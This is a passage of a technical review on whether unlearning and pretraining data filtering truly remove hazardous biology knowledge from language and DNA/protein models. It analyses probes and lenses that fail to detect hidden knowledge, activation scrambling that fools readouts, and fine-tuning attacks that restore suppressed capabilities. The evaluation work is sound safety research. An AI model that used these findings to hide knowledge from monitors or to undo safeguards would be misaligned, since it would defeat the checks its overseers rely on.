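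The paper's example of successful erasure has a similar problem. A decoder on layer 28 of the PARS model produced "2 Silicon Valley techies" when asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted the stag party. A decoder on a model that had never learned the fact would more likely have produced a year. PARS also trained against layer 28 on MUSE-News, along with layers 24, 26 and 30, so the training was meant to make readouts fail there. A decoder on an earlier layer would be a fairer test.

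Reisizadeh and colleagues did not run PARS on WMDP-Bio, so their results don't show whether it works on knowledge from pretraining, which may be harder to remove.

### Relearning from activations that hold no information

Even a perfect version of PARS, whose activations no decoder could read, would not necessarily resist relearning. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give a tiny example. The input $x$ is either −1 or 1, the correct answer equals $x$, and the model's activation is $z = ax$. A developer releases the model with $a = 0$. The activation is then always 0, so no readout of any kind can recover the answer from it. With squared error, the loss is

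$$\mathcal{L}(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a - 1)^2$$

and one step of gradient descent with step size 1 moves $a$ from 0 to 1, after which the model is always right. The model had lost its link between input and answer, but that link was trivial to relearn.

Slow relearning can be misleading too. Rosati and colleagues trained a small BERT model on a task and then scrubbed the task from its activations. The scrubbed model needed about 252 training steps to recover, while a model that had never learned the task needed only about 75. In one run, they multiplied the scrubbed model's query weights by 32 and divided its key weights by 32. These weights control which tokens influence one another, and the two changes cancel, so the model's activations and outputs stayed the same, but recovery time fell from 280 steps to 25. PARS's advantage on MUSE-News might also shrink against an attacker who adjusted the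 weights beforehand or tuned the learning rate, although nobody has reported trying this on PARS.

### Circuit breaking

Circuit breaking scrambles activations without training against a particular readout. Let $h$ be the original model's activation for a harmful text and $h'$ the new model's activation for the same text. Zou and colleagues minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \max\big(0, \cos(h', h)\big)$$

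at layers 10 and 20 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, together with a term that keeps harmless activations in place. The loss reaches zero once the two vectors are at right angles. In an example with the beginning of a harmful answer, the activations turned away from their old directions from layer 10 onwards. They often also became much longer, which the loss does not require and which resembles the effect of RMU.

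A model could satisfy this loss without losing any information. It could split the numbers in each activation into pairs and replace every pair $(a, b)$ with $(-b, a)$. The new vector is at right angles to the old one, because $-ab + ab = 0$, but reversing the replacement recovers the original exactly. As with nostalgebraist's rotated GPT-2, the logit lens would fail, but a newly trained linear probe would do as well as before. A null result from the lens is therefore almost no evidence that the information is gone, and one from a trained probe is somewhat stronger evidence.

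Zou and colleagues intended circuit breaking to stop harmful output, not to erase knowledge. Across a range of attacks, it cut the average success rate against Llama-3 from 38.1% to 3.8%. They also note that a probe can detect when circuit breaking is active. If so, the model still distinguishes harmful text from other text, which a model never trained on the subject might not do.

EleutherAI's *unlearn*, a collection of unlearning code, describes a similar concern about circuit breaking, which is that a network could apply one linear transformation to all forget-set activations and an attacker could learn its inverse. The project adds a loss that pushes the activations of different forget-set texts to be orthogonal, so that each text gets its own transformation. That should make the inverse harder to learn, but it also makes probes less informative. A probe trained on half of the WMDP questions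 could fail on the other half simply because the model had transformed them differently.

### Tuned-lens unlearning

The same project includes a method that trains against the tuned lens. Training can satisfy a loss on the model's output by changing only the last few layers, so the method adds a loss at the output of every module (the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer). It first trains a tuned lens for each module, using the original model's output matrix. It then fine-tunes the model so that, on forget-set text, each lens predicts badly or spreads its probability as evenly as possible over the vocabulary.

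Training a model until a tuned lens on its intermediate layers gives an even spread over tokens should remove knowledge in earlier layers that output-based methods leave alone. But if the tuned lens then finds nothing, that mainly shows that the training worked, and the logit lens is similar enough that its results are suspect too. If the lenses stay fixed during unlearning, the training can also move the information to directions they don't read, where a newly trained probe might find it. An even spread also doesn't indicate ignorance, because a model that knows no virology would still assign higher probability to nouns after "the virus infects the".

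EleutherAI acknowledges that a module can perform at chance on the forget set while its weights still hold knowledge that later modules don't use. Another of its algorithms therefore trains the model to resemble one with little hazardous knowledge, instead of training it to defeat a readout. The algorithm takes an early pretraining checkpoint of the same model, which still scored near chance on the hazardous subject, and fits a linear map from the checkpoint's activations to the finished model's. It then trains the finished model to match the mapped activations on forget-set text. This target is better because it comes from a model that had little of the knowledge, but the method still constrains only the activations.

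EleutherAI also tested whether unlearning fails because it has to preserve the model's other abilities. It tuned several algorithms until they performed well, then repeated the unlearning without the retain term, which protects those abilities. The resulting models still did not resist relearning when fine-tuned on the forget set. EleutherAI compared them with a filtered model from the Deep Ignorance project.

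## Readouts on language models pretrained on filtered data

The models O'Brien and colleagues released with *Deep Ignorance* are the best filtered models to use as a baseline for readouts, but no linear probe, logit lens or tuned lens results on them are known. The paper and its appendices report none and leave the question of what ignorance looks like inside a model to future work.

The evidence on these models comes from their answers, fine-tuning, and one attack on their activations. A separate study did probe filtered language models, but for the topic of a text rather than the answer to a question.

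### The Deep Ignorance models

Each model has 6.9 billion weights in 32 layers. O'Brien and colleagues trained each one on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion contained more scientific papers and more questions with answers.

Both filters use a list of 6,178 technical terms characteristic of papers on hazardous biology, which another language model extracted from about 15,000 such papers. The strong filter drops every document with two or more of these terms. It removed 8.42% of the web documents, or about 35 million, and 9.36% of the documents in the final training stage. The weak filter applies the same rule to the web documents, but in the final stage a small classifier rechecks the flagged documents, so only 4.96% of that stage's documents are removed.

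Even the weak filter removed a lot of harmless text, including a news report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic and an article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short. On labelled test documents, the list of terms caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The filtered models were therefore also trained without some ordinary text on medicine and virology. Nobody has measured how many hazardous documents remained in the training data after filtering.

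The filtered models and their unfiltered counterpart trained on the same number of tokens. To reach that total, the filtered models saw some of the remaining text more than once. This repetition is a small difference between the models, in addition to the missing documents.

EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered*, the twin's model card, lists 18 models in the suite, with 101 checkpoints from the first stage of training and 11 from the final one. A researcher could run the same readout on successive checkpoints to see when the twins' scores separate. O'Brien and colleagues also released versions of the filtered and unfiltered models with circuit breaking, which scrambles the activations that hazardous text produces. The suite therefore includes a model that lacks the knowledge, one with scrambled activations, one with both properties and one with neither.

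### Multiple choice and separately scored answers

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio both in the usual multiple-choice format and by scoring each answer separately. For separate scoring, the tester computes the average log probability per token that the model gives to each candidate answer $a$ after the question $q$,

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_t \log P(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})$$

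and takes the candidate with the highest score as the model's choice. This leaves out 197 questions that need the full list of options, for example because one option is "both A and C".

| Model | All questions | 405 guessable questions | Other 868 questions | Answers scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
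| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

The guessable questions are those that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone. Elsewhere the paper gives slightly different scores for the other 868 questions, such as 35.4% for the strong filter, but the differences don't matter here.

When each answer is scored separately, both filtered models score at chance, given a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. On the 868 harder multiple-choice questions, they score about six standard errors above chance, which is roughly half the twin's margin.

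Separate scoring is a harder test, and even Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a much stronger model, drops from 72.4% to 46.3% on it. But this difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the discrepancy. If the filtered models had kept half of the twin's margin under separate scoring too, they would have scored about 31%, and the test has enough questions to detect that. So something helps the filtered models only when all four options are shown together.

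The filtered models do not score lower because they are unfamiliar with the multiple-choice format. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered twin and the weak-filter model on nearly 99,000 further multiple-choice documents, after removing any with flagged terms. Both models improved by about two points on the harder questions, and the gap between them hardly changed, from 9.7 points to 9.8. If the filtered model had known the facts but struggled to match them to answer letters, this training should have narrowed the gap.

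### Shortcuts

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the filtered models' multiple-choice scores come from shortcuts, ways to pick the right option without the knowledge being tested. The two filtered models score 40% and 41% on the full benchmark, while always picking the longest option scores 46%, so the models' scores need not reflect any hazardous knowledge.

The 868 harder questions still contain shortcuts, because the filter for guessable questions removed only those that all three guessing models got right. Without the question text, the three models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1% on the full benchmark. Subtracting the 405 questions that all three guessed correctly leaves scores of about 34%, 29% and 27% on the other 868. Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the three, does about as well on these without the question text as the filtered models do with it.

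Some of these guesses rely on knowledge of biology. Filtering out documents about pathogens lowered the two filtered models' scores by 24 and 17 points on the guessable questions, compared with about nine on the others. The drop on the guessable questions would have been small if they tested only the ability to spot cues like length. A model can often guess an answer because only one of the four options is a true statement, but it needs some biology to recognize which one.

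One of the guessable questions asks what the RNA-dependent RNA polymerase does when influenza A viruses replicate. The correct option, that it copies the viral RNA genome and transcribes messenger RNA from it, is the longest of the four. Anyone who knows that influenza is an RNA virus that does not insert itself into its host's genome can rule out at least one of the other options. It is also clear from the enzyme's name that it makes RNA from RNA. A model could therefore answer correctly using the option's length, textbook biology or the question's wording, without needing anything the filter was meant to remove.

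### An attack on the activations

O'Brien and colleagues' closest experiment to a readout is an attack that alters the model's activations. They searched for a change at layers 0, 8, 16, 24 and 30 that made the model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same change while the model answered the test questions. The attack was effective on multiple-choice questions, even against the filtered models, but it failed when each answer was scored separately.

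A single change can't supply the answers to hundreds of different questions, and neither can removing a fixed direction from an RMU model. The paper proposes that the attack taught the models general heuristics for multiple-choice questions, which fits its failure when answers were scored separately. Unlocking hidden facts about pathogens should have raised scores in both formats. The explanation is still a guess, since nobody has checked which cues the altered models use.

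This attack changes the model's computation and then scores the output, so it is not a readout. But like a linear probe, it learns from correct answers. If 32 examples are enough to teach a model to exploit the format, a probe trained on half of WMDP-Bio could learn to do the same, since it has about twenty times as many examples.

### Resistance to fine-tuning

Fine-tuning provides better evidence that the filtered models lack hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on WMDP's biology forget set for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, and the models largely resisted learning the material. The forget set includes papers used to write the benchmark's questions, so a rise in score would not have shown that the models contained the answers before fine-tuning.

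Training on unrelated text is a cleaner test for suppressed knowledge. After the same amount of fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology had not changed, whereas circuit breaking quickly stopped working on the unfiltered model. In a similar test, training an RMU model on maths problems alone restored most of the knowledge it had seemed to lose. If the filtered models had held much suppressed knowledge, the Wikipedia training would probably have restored some of it too.

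### Probes that read the topic

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* comes closest to a set of readouts on filtered language models. The paper uses medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects and trains models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Some models train on data without medical documents, and others on data in which only the medical tokens are filtered. Token filtering either replaces each medical token with a placeholder (removal) or keeps the tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them (masking).

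The filtering worked well by behavioural measures. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, and one trained with masking produced text attributing botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media. Linear probes were trained on each model's activations, at every layer, to classify tokens as medical or non-medical. The probes did only slightly worse on the filtered models than on the unfiltered one, and the gap shrank as the models grew.

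A model can recognise a subject it has almost no knowledge of. The paper suggests that filtered models learn to distinguish the kinds of token they were trained on from other kinds. A probe that detects when circuit breaking is active is weak evidence that the model still has the knowledge, since the same kind of probe could well succeed on a filtered model.

Probe performance on finer distinctions depends more on a model's training data. A second test used probes to distinguish medical papers on neurology from papers on infectious disease. On models with 61 million weights, the probes did substantially worse after token filtering than after document filtering or no filtering. Probes separated either field from non-medical text about equally well on all three kinds of model. This is only one comparison between two fields, on very small models, but it suggests that a probe for fine distinctions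 within a subject is a better indicator of knowledge than a probe for the subject itself. Neither kind of probe tests whether the model can answer a medical question.

A probe that reads answers would be more interesting to run on the masked model than on the removal model. The masked model is given medical text as context throughout training, so, as the paper notes, it may come to represent that text in a non-trivial way even though it never learns to produce it. A trained probe might find such representations even where the logit lens misses them. The relearning results are weak evidence that they exist. At 1.8 billion weights, the removal model needed about four times as many tokens of medical text as the masked model to catch up with the unfiltered model.

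The same paper describes gradient routing, a related approach in which developers try to confine knowledge of a subject to one part of the model during pretraining so that they can remove it later. Researchers could test whether this worked by using a readout to look for answers in the rest of the model.

### Ignorance without a filtered model

Peleg and colleagues try to detect ignorance without recovering any answers. For each question $q_i$ about a subject, they write a version $a_i$ without the identifying names, average the activations at one layer over each text, and subtract:

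$$\Delta v_i = h(q_i) - h(a_i)$$

They expect these differences to point in similar directions only if the model knows the subject. In ten models with 7 to 14 billion weights, the differences for 96 questions about Harry Potter were far better aligned than those for 100 questions about TOFU's invented authors.

The contrast may have a simpler explanation. All the Harry Potter questions concern one fictional world, but 100 TOFU questions must cover at least five authors. The differences might scatter because the questions are about different people, not because the model was never trained on them. Peleg and colleagues also tried Star Wars in place of Harry Potter, but the problem remains because Star Wars is also a single fictional world. Running the same questions through a filtered model and its unfiltered twin would solve it, because only the training data would differ.

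### What a readout should find in an ignorant model

In the absence of published readouts, the behavioural results at least allow a prediction. Let $u$ be the share of questions that a readout can answer without any hazardous knowledge, and suppose that it guesses the rest. Its expected accuracy on an ignorant model is then

$$A_0 = u + \frac{1-u}{4}$$

which is 25% only if $u$ is zero. An accuracy of 46%, which is what the longest-option rule achieves, corresponds to $u = 0.28$. Now suppose that hazardous knowledge would answer a share $k$ of the remaining questions. The accuracy on a model that has the knowledge, $A_1$, satisfies

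$$1 - A_1 = (1-k)(1-A_0)$$

With the scores of the unfiltered and strong-filter models, $k$ is 21% for all questions, 13% for the harder multiple-choice questions and 16% for separately scored answers. These rough figures suggest that the missing documents account for only about one in eight to one in five questions. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered twin just long enough to pass 50% on WMDP-Bio, so it contains little more of this knowledge than the filtered models do. Even a perfect readout would show only a modest difference between them.

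Different readouts should give different values of $A_0$. At the last layer, the logit lens should match the strong-filter model's output score of about 40% on the full benchmark, so a lens score of 40% at an earlier layer would not indicate hidden knowledge. A tuned lens should behave similarly.

A linear probe trained on hundreds of correct answer letters could score higher than the model itself, because it will learn to favour the longest option if the activations encode which one that is. Nobody has reported whether they encode this in a form that a linear probe can use, but probes often recover details that a model doesn't need. If the activations do encode it, the probe would score at least six points above the strong-filter model's output, and anyone who compared only those two scores would mistake the gap for hidden knowledge.

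By the same reasoning, the near-chance probe results on RMU fit its disruption of the activations better than they fit a lack of knowledge. A model that merely lacked the knowledge would still represent the answer options, and a probe should still score above chance by using their lengths and ordinary biology. The logit lens got 31.8% from the RMU version of Zephyr, well below the 40% that the strong-filter model scores by its output, even though Zephyr was better at multiple-choice tests before unlearning.

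General biology knowledge also raises $A_0$, and filtering leaves most of it in place. MMLU accuracy was 44.9% for the unfiltered model, 43.2% with the strong filter and 44.8% with the weak one. Training on false biology may raise $A_0$ too. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the hazardous papers with incorrect technical content, then added them to the final stage of training. They expected this to make the filtered models worse at WMDP-Bio, but it often made them better. They guess that biology-like text made the models more responsive to biological terms and so better at exploiting shortcuts. Some correct facts may also have survived the rewriting. In either case, a readout could improve after training on text that was meant to be false.

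The third source of correct answers is the prompt, as when the filtered models answered questions about a paper from its abstract. Leaving out abstracts and worked examples removes the most obvious help. Presenting candidate answers one at a time also stops the readout from comparing them, but a probe could still learn that long answers are more often correct, so the candidates would need to be similar in length. The question itself will always contain some information about the answer, as the RNA polymerase question does.

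### Suppression during pretraining

A model trained on filtered data can still learn the filtered subject from text that gets past the filter. *DETER* filters out the most medical fifth of the training data, by tokens, and trains on the rest. To limit such learning, it also takes one gradient ascent step after every 50 ordinary steps, using the most strongly medical of the removed documents. This makes the model worse at predicting them.

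The paper measures how much medical text, in millions of tokens, an attacker needs to bring each model's loss on PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, down to that of an unfiltered model.

| Weights | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
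| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, overcoming DETER takes about 20 times as much fine-tuning as overcoming document filtering alone, and this advantage grows with scale. DETER does little harm to other abilities, although biology suffers somewhat. The protection is still weak in absolute terms, since two million fine-tuning tokens are only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

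The filtered models catch up after only 100,000 tokens, perhaps a few dozen papers, which is far too little text to teach a model much medicine. The fine-tuning probably teaches the style and vocabulary of biomedical papers, which is enough to lower the model's loss on more of them. This would also explain why the Deep Ignorance models seem so much harder to retrain, since their test requires correct answers to specific questions, which a model can't get from style and vocabulary.

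DETER models also do worse on medical questions than document-filtered models. Before any fine-tuning, the largest DETER model's loss on the correct answers was 4.09 higher than the unfiltered model's, while the document-filtered model's was 1.27 higher. Part of this difference could be a real lack of knowledge, if the suppression undoes what the model learns from medical documents that the filter missed. But part of it is probably suppressed output, because the training explicitly rewards the model for giving medical text a low probability. By the end of a longer attack, the DETER model's loss on these questions had fallen to the token-filtered model's level but remained above the document-filtered model's.

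A DETER model has some of the same drawbacks for readouts as an unlearned one because it trained on the removed documents, if only in reverse. A null result could therefore reflect either missing knowledge or learned avoidance. A model that has only had its pretraining data filtered is easier to retrain, but it is a better example of a model that lacks the knowledge.

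## Readouts on biological sequence models with viruses filtered out

No published probe has read answers from a filtered language model, but some probes of filtered DNA and protein models have succeeded. These models work much like language models, except that their tokens are the letters of a biological sequence. Evo 2, a genome model, learned to predict the next letter by training on about nine trillion letters of DNA, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*. Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants, from the training data but kept viruses that infect bacteria.

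In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) built a set of tests called BioRiskEval to find out how well this filter works. They conclude from their probes that Evo 2 has probably acquired harmful knowledge despite the filter.

### The BioRiskEval probes

These probes predict a number instead of an answer letter. Wei and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on viral sequences and trained a linear regression on each layer's activations to predict laboratory measurements. They scored each probe by the correlation between its predictions and the measured values, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

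One probe predicted how strongly mutations affect viral proteins, using 14 datasets. The other predicted the virulence of influenza strains. As a control, Wei and colleagues ran the same probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a text model with the same number of layers and vector size as Evo 2 but no training on DNA sequences. Evo 2's correlations were 52.8% higher than Llama's on mutation effects and 77% higher on virulence, which implies that Llama's were about 0.10 and 0.26.

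| Task | Examples for fitting | Examples for testing | Evo 2 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation effects (rank correlation) | 5,600 | 148,505 | 0.159 | about 0.10 |
| Virulence (ordinary correlation) | 37 | 332 | 0.46 | about 0.26 |

Measured by squared correlation, the predictions can account for 21% of the variation in virulence with Evo 2 and 7% with Llama. The mutation result is much weaker, and Wei and colleagues call such correlations modest.

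The correlation of 0.46 comes from the best layer, and the paper describes no separate validation set for choosing that layer, so the score is probably a little too high. Llama's score also comes from its best layer, so the difference between the two scores is more reliable than either score alone. With 332 test strains, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.05, which is too small to explain the whole gap. But the probe was fitted on only 37 strains, and a different 37 might have given quite different scores.

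For mutation effects, another 1,400 examples were used to choose the layer. An appendix gives a different split, with 7,384 training and 1,868 test examples. Without regularization, a regression with 4,096 weights and only 5,600 examples fits a lot of noise, so 0.159 may understate how well a linear probe could do on Evo 2. Llama's score may be too low for the same reason.

Wei and colleagues point out that the Evo 2 probe's score of 0.159 is close to that of ESM 2, a protein model trained with viral data. That comparison favours Evo 2, because they scored ESM 2 by its output alone, with no labelled examples, while the probe on Evo 2 had 5,600. When scored by its own output, on a slightly larger dataset, Evo 2 scored only 0.034. A fair comparison would use the same kind of probe on both models.

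### Three explanations

The probes could have succeeded for three reasons:

- Viral data slipped through the filter.
- Evo 2 generalised from the data that the filter allowed.
- The probe learned the relation between sequences and measurements from its own labels.

The labels must explain at least part of the virulence result, because Evo 2 trained only on sequences. No version of it, filtered or not, would have seen a virulence measurement. A language model can learn a hazardous fact from a paper that states it, but a genome model can at most learn patterns that correlate with virulence. Mutation effects are a little different, because mutations that damage a virus rarely survive in nature. A model that has seen many viral sequences can therefore partly infer the damage from how unlikely a mutated sequence looks.

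The mathematics of the virulence probe shows how much depends on the labels. With 4,096 weights and 37 examples, infinitely many probes fit the training data exactly. The standard choice is the one with the smallest weights. If Wei and colleagues used it, the prediction for a new strain with activations $h$ is

$$\hat y(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{37} c_i(h)\,y_i, \qquad c(h) = (HH^\top)^{-1}Hh$$

Here $y_i$ is the measured virulence of training strain $i$, and the rows of $H$ are the activations of the 37 training strains. Every prediction is a weighted sum of the 37 measured values. The weights $c_i$ depend only on how similar the strains' Evo 2 activations are to one another, so all the information about virulence comes from the measured values.

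If closely related strains tend to be similarly virulent, a probe can predict virulence well on any model that gives related strains similar activations. Wei and colleagues balanced their random split by virulence but did not separate strains by ancestry. Many test strains therefore probably had close relatives among the 37 training strains.

The Llama control excludes only an extreme version of the label explanation, in which the activations of any large network would work equally well. A milder version remains possible, in which Evo 2 is just better at measuring how similar two DNA sequences are. Evo 2 reads DNA one letter at a time, whereas Llama's tokeniser, built for ordinary text, splits it into irregular chunks. The control also doesn't distinguish between viral data slipping through the filter and Evo 2 generalising from permitted data, since either would put Evo 2 ahead of Llama.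 And Llama still reached more than half of Evo 2's correlation on both tasks, which suggests that labels and raw sequences can produce much of the correlation without any training on DNA.

### Untrained networks and simple sequence features

Evo 2 with random weights would be a better control than Llama because it would process DNA the same way as the trained model. Like a control task, it would measure how much of the score comes from the probe.

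A protein model with random weights still places similar sequences fairly close together, so *Diffusion Sequence Models for Enhanced Protein Representation and Generation* (2025) used one as a control for probes. By the formula above, this closeness may be enough for a virulence probe to work.

*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) tested six models of brain recordings by training probes on their activations. On sleep and on emotion tasks, three of the six did at least as well with random weights as with their pretrained ones. Results from two sets of random weights for the same model differed by 0.030 on average, so a careful random-weight control would use several sets.

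A still simpler control uses no network. Civale, Bagdanov and Magi (2026), in *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition*, counted how often each possible run of six DNA letters occurs in a sequence. The counts form a vector of $4^6 = 4{,}096$ numbers, the same length as Evo 2's activations. Classifiers trained on these counts beat classifiers trained on the activations of a smaller Evo 2, with one billion weights, on 52 of 57 datasets. Adding the activations to the counts made the classifiers worse on average.

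That comparison probably underrates Evo 2. Civale and colleagues read only the final layer, but Wei and colleagues found that probes on the larger model get worse after layer 28, where the activations become extremely large. Most of the 57 datasets also concern gene regulation, which may depend more on short runs of letters than virulence does.

In *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*, Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026) trained probes on layer 26 of the larger Evo 2 to detect bacterial genes for antibiotic resistance. To control for simple features, they matched nearly every resistance gene with a non-resistance gene from the same genome that had a similar length and mix of DNA letters. Given one gene of each kind, a linear probe would score the resistance gene higher 89% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So Evo 2's activations can hold more information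 than length and overall composition, at least for bacteria, which were in its training data.

Comparing Evo 2 with a virulence probe trained on letter counts would show whether Evo 2 improves prediction. The probe would also be a better baseline for judging risk than a chat model, because someone without Evo 2 would turn to a simple statistical method. Evo 2 adds danger only to the extent that it outperforms that method.

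### Adding the missing viruses back

Comparing Evo 2 with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data would show whether the probes depend on the missing data. No such model is known, but Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on the kind of viruses the filter had removed, which allows a rough version of the comparison.

The fine-tuning changed the model's output much more than the probes' results. After 2,000 steps on viral sequences, the output's correlation with measured mutation effects had risen from 0.034 to 0.164, while the probe's had hardly changed. For virulence, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned on influenza sequences. The model became much better at predicting such sequences within 100 steps, but the best probe improved by only 5%, to about 0.48.

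Probe scores on mutation effects stayed flat after fine-tuning on the removed data, which Wei and colleagues take as a sign that the knowledge was in the activations all along. A simpler explanation is that the probes never relied on what the filter removed, since restoring it should otherwise have raised their scores. Fine-tuning at the end of training isn't the same as pretraining on the full data, so a model trained without the filter could still score higher, but the result makes the probes look like a poor measure of whether the filter worked.

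Evo 2's poor output before fine-tuning is also evidence against a large leak of these viruses into its training data. A model trained on many of them would probably have scored higher than 0.034 at ranking their mutations.

Viral material can also get past a filter inside host genomes, where some viruses leave pieces of themselves. In *ViroBench*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on the activations of 66 models to sort viruses into taxonomic groups. AIDO.DNA-7B, which was trained without viral genomes, scored 69.9 out of 100, not far below the 75.9 of the best model trained on viruses. They attribute this score to viral remnants in host genomes, but did not test this by removing the remnants. Remnants are unlikely to explain the BioRiskEval virulence result, because influenza doesn't normally insert itself into its host's genome.

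### Protein models with and without viruses

The best evidence on generalisation comes from protein models that have unfiltered counterparts. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with the ESM-2 architecture, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. They trained some models on the full dataset and removed viral proteins, 0.9% of the data, for the others. They trained only one model of each kind, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of the smaller effects.

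In one test, Maiwald and colleagues used a linear probe to predict which parts of a protein, far apart in its sequence, touch when it folds. The probe's input is the model's attention weights, which set how strongly positions in the sequence influence one another. They fitted the probe on 20 non-viral proteins and tested it on 1,403 viral ones. Another test, which uses no probe, compares the model's output with measured mutation effects in 31 viral datasets. The table shows how much performance the filtered models lost relative to their unfiltered counterparts.

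| Weights | Folding probe on viral proteins | Mutation-effect correlation on viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | −1.6 points | −0.019 (not significant) |
| 650 million | −1.7 points | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | −2.8 points | −0.124 |

The folding probe was trained without viral labels, so it can't have learned anything specific to viruses from them. Filtering still lowered its score by only a few points. Viral proteins fold by the same physics as all others, and a model can learn the general rules from permitted data. This is the clearest example of a readout that works on a filtered model because of generalisation.

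The ability to predict mutation effects also transfers partly from non-viral to viral proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 and the filtered model's by 0.071. The filtered model got about a third of the improvement (confidence interval 13% to 60%) without training on any viral proteins. In the larger models, filtering harmed predictions of a protein's stability less than predictions of how well the virus functions. This is consistent with transfer from non-viral proteins, since stability is a property of proteins in general.

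Labels from permitted data can close some of the remaining gap. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model, trained with a stricter filter that also removed non-viral relatives of viral proteins, to predict measured mutation effects in non-viral proteins only. Its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. A probe fitted directly on viral labels, as in BioRiskEval, has an even easier task. However, the missing viral data still mattered, because the unfiltered model also improved with the same fine-tuning and finished 0.091 ahead.

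Knowledge of particular viral sequences carries over much less. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families, sequence prediction got worse mostly for those families, so the models had learned little about one family from the others. Wei and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned Evo 2. Training on some species of a viral genus quickly improved its predictions for another species in the genus. But when they held out a whole genus, training on the rest of its family left predictions for that genus well short of normal or barely changed. So Evo 2 probably didn't learn much about influenza in particular from the bacterial viruses in its training data.

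Influenza matters most for interpreting BioRiskEval because it accounts for all the virulence data and half of the 14 mutation datasets. In the 3-billion-parameter protein models, filtering lowered the mutation-effect correlation for the influenza family by only 0.018. Taken alone, this result suggests that a positive readout on influenza doesn't require viral training data.

But the unfiltered models may not have learned much about influenza either. Maiwald and colleagues removed close matches to 917 influenza proteins from the training data for all their models, including the unfiltered ones, to keep test material out. Some protein models also learn the family poorly, even with viruses in the training data. An otherwise identical version of Evo 2 trained on influenza genomes might do considerably better.

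### Recognising a virus and predicting what it does

A probe can also succeed on a filtered model by recognising which category a sequence belongs to. In *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to tell proteins of human viruses from those of cellular organisms. The two groups were linearly separable even in the activations of ESM3-open, a model trained without viral sequences.

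Part of the reason is that viral proteins are unfamiliar to the models. In every model family that Bigot and colleagues studied, the main direction of variation in the activations closely tracked how badly the model predicted a protein. Ordinary cellular proteins were at one end, random sequences at the other, and viral proteins in between. A model's activations can therefore set viral proteins apart because the model was trained on few or none of them. If so, filtering could even make this kind of probe more accurate.

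The probes did better than a classifier that used only the model's prediction error, so unfamiliarity isn't the whole explanation. They also beat classifiers based on length, on composition and on pairs of neighbouring letters. Across the models, they still worked on viral families left out of the probes' training. So a model can represent some general difference between viral and cellular proteins without having trained on viruses. But a probe that detects this difference only identifies a category, like the probes for medical text in filtered language models, and an attacker already knows that the protein is viral.

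A model can also predict finer categories without pretraining. In the taxonomic test of Ye, Hu and colleagues, the largest Evo 2, with 40 billion weights, scored 58.5, while a small conventional network trained only on the task's labels scored 66.1. The test viruses all belonged to genera absent from the training labels, so neither model could succeed just by matching close relatives.

A harder train-test split can change the results a great deal. Ye, Hu and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict what kind of host a virus infects. With Evo 2's activations, the score was 81.3 when the test viruses came from genera not in the training set, but only 45.7 when they had been discovered later than the training viruses. The BioRiskEval virulence probe was not tested on either kind of split.

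The virulence probe may be more like these category probes than it seems. If some influenza lineages are more virulent than others, a probe could reach a correlation well above zero by recognising a strain's lineage and predicting that lineage's average virulence. Predicting which of two closely related strains is more virulent would be much better evidence of hazardous knowledge, because recognising the lineage would not help.

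One could test this by fitting the probe on some lineages and measuring how well it ranks the strains within each of the others. Running the same test on matched models trained with and without viral sequences would show whether any success depended on that data. The protein models of Maiwald and colleagues are the obvious candidates, but the researchers have withheld the weights to limit misuse, so for now only they can run the test on those models.

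## What a null result says about ignorance

Suppose that a linear probe scores 25% on held-out WMDP-Bio questions at every layer of a model, which is no better than guessing. It follows that the model is ignorant of hazardous biology only if all of these are true:

- The readout is sensitive enough to find the answers when the activations contain them.
- The prompts call up the knowledge.
- Whatever the weights hold shows up in the activations.
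- Nobody trained the model to defeat the readout.
- The benchmark covers the hazard.
- An ignorant model would get the same score.

The inference from a null result to ignorance fails if even one of its assumptions is false. For example, probes found almost nothing in RMU models because the facts were in the weights but never reached the activations.

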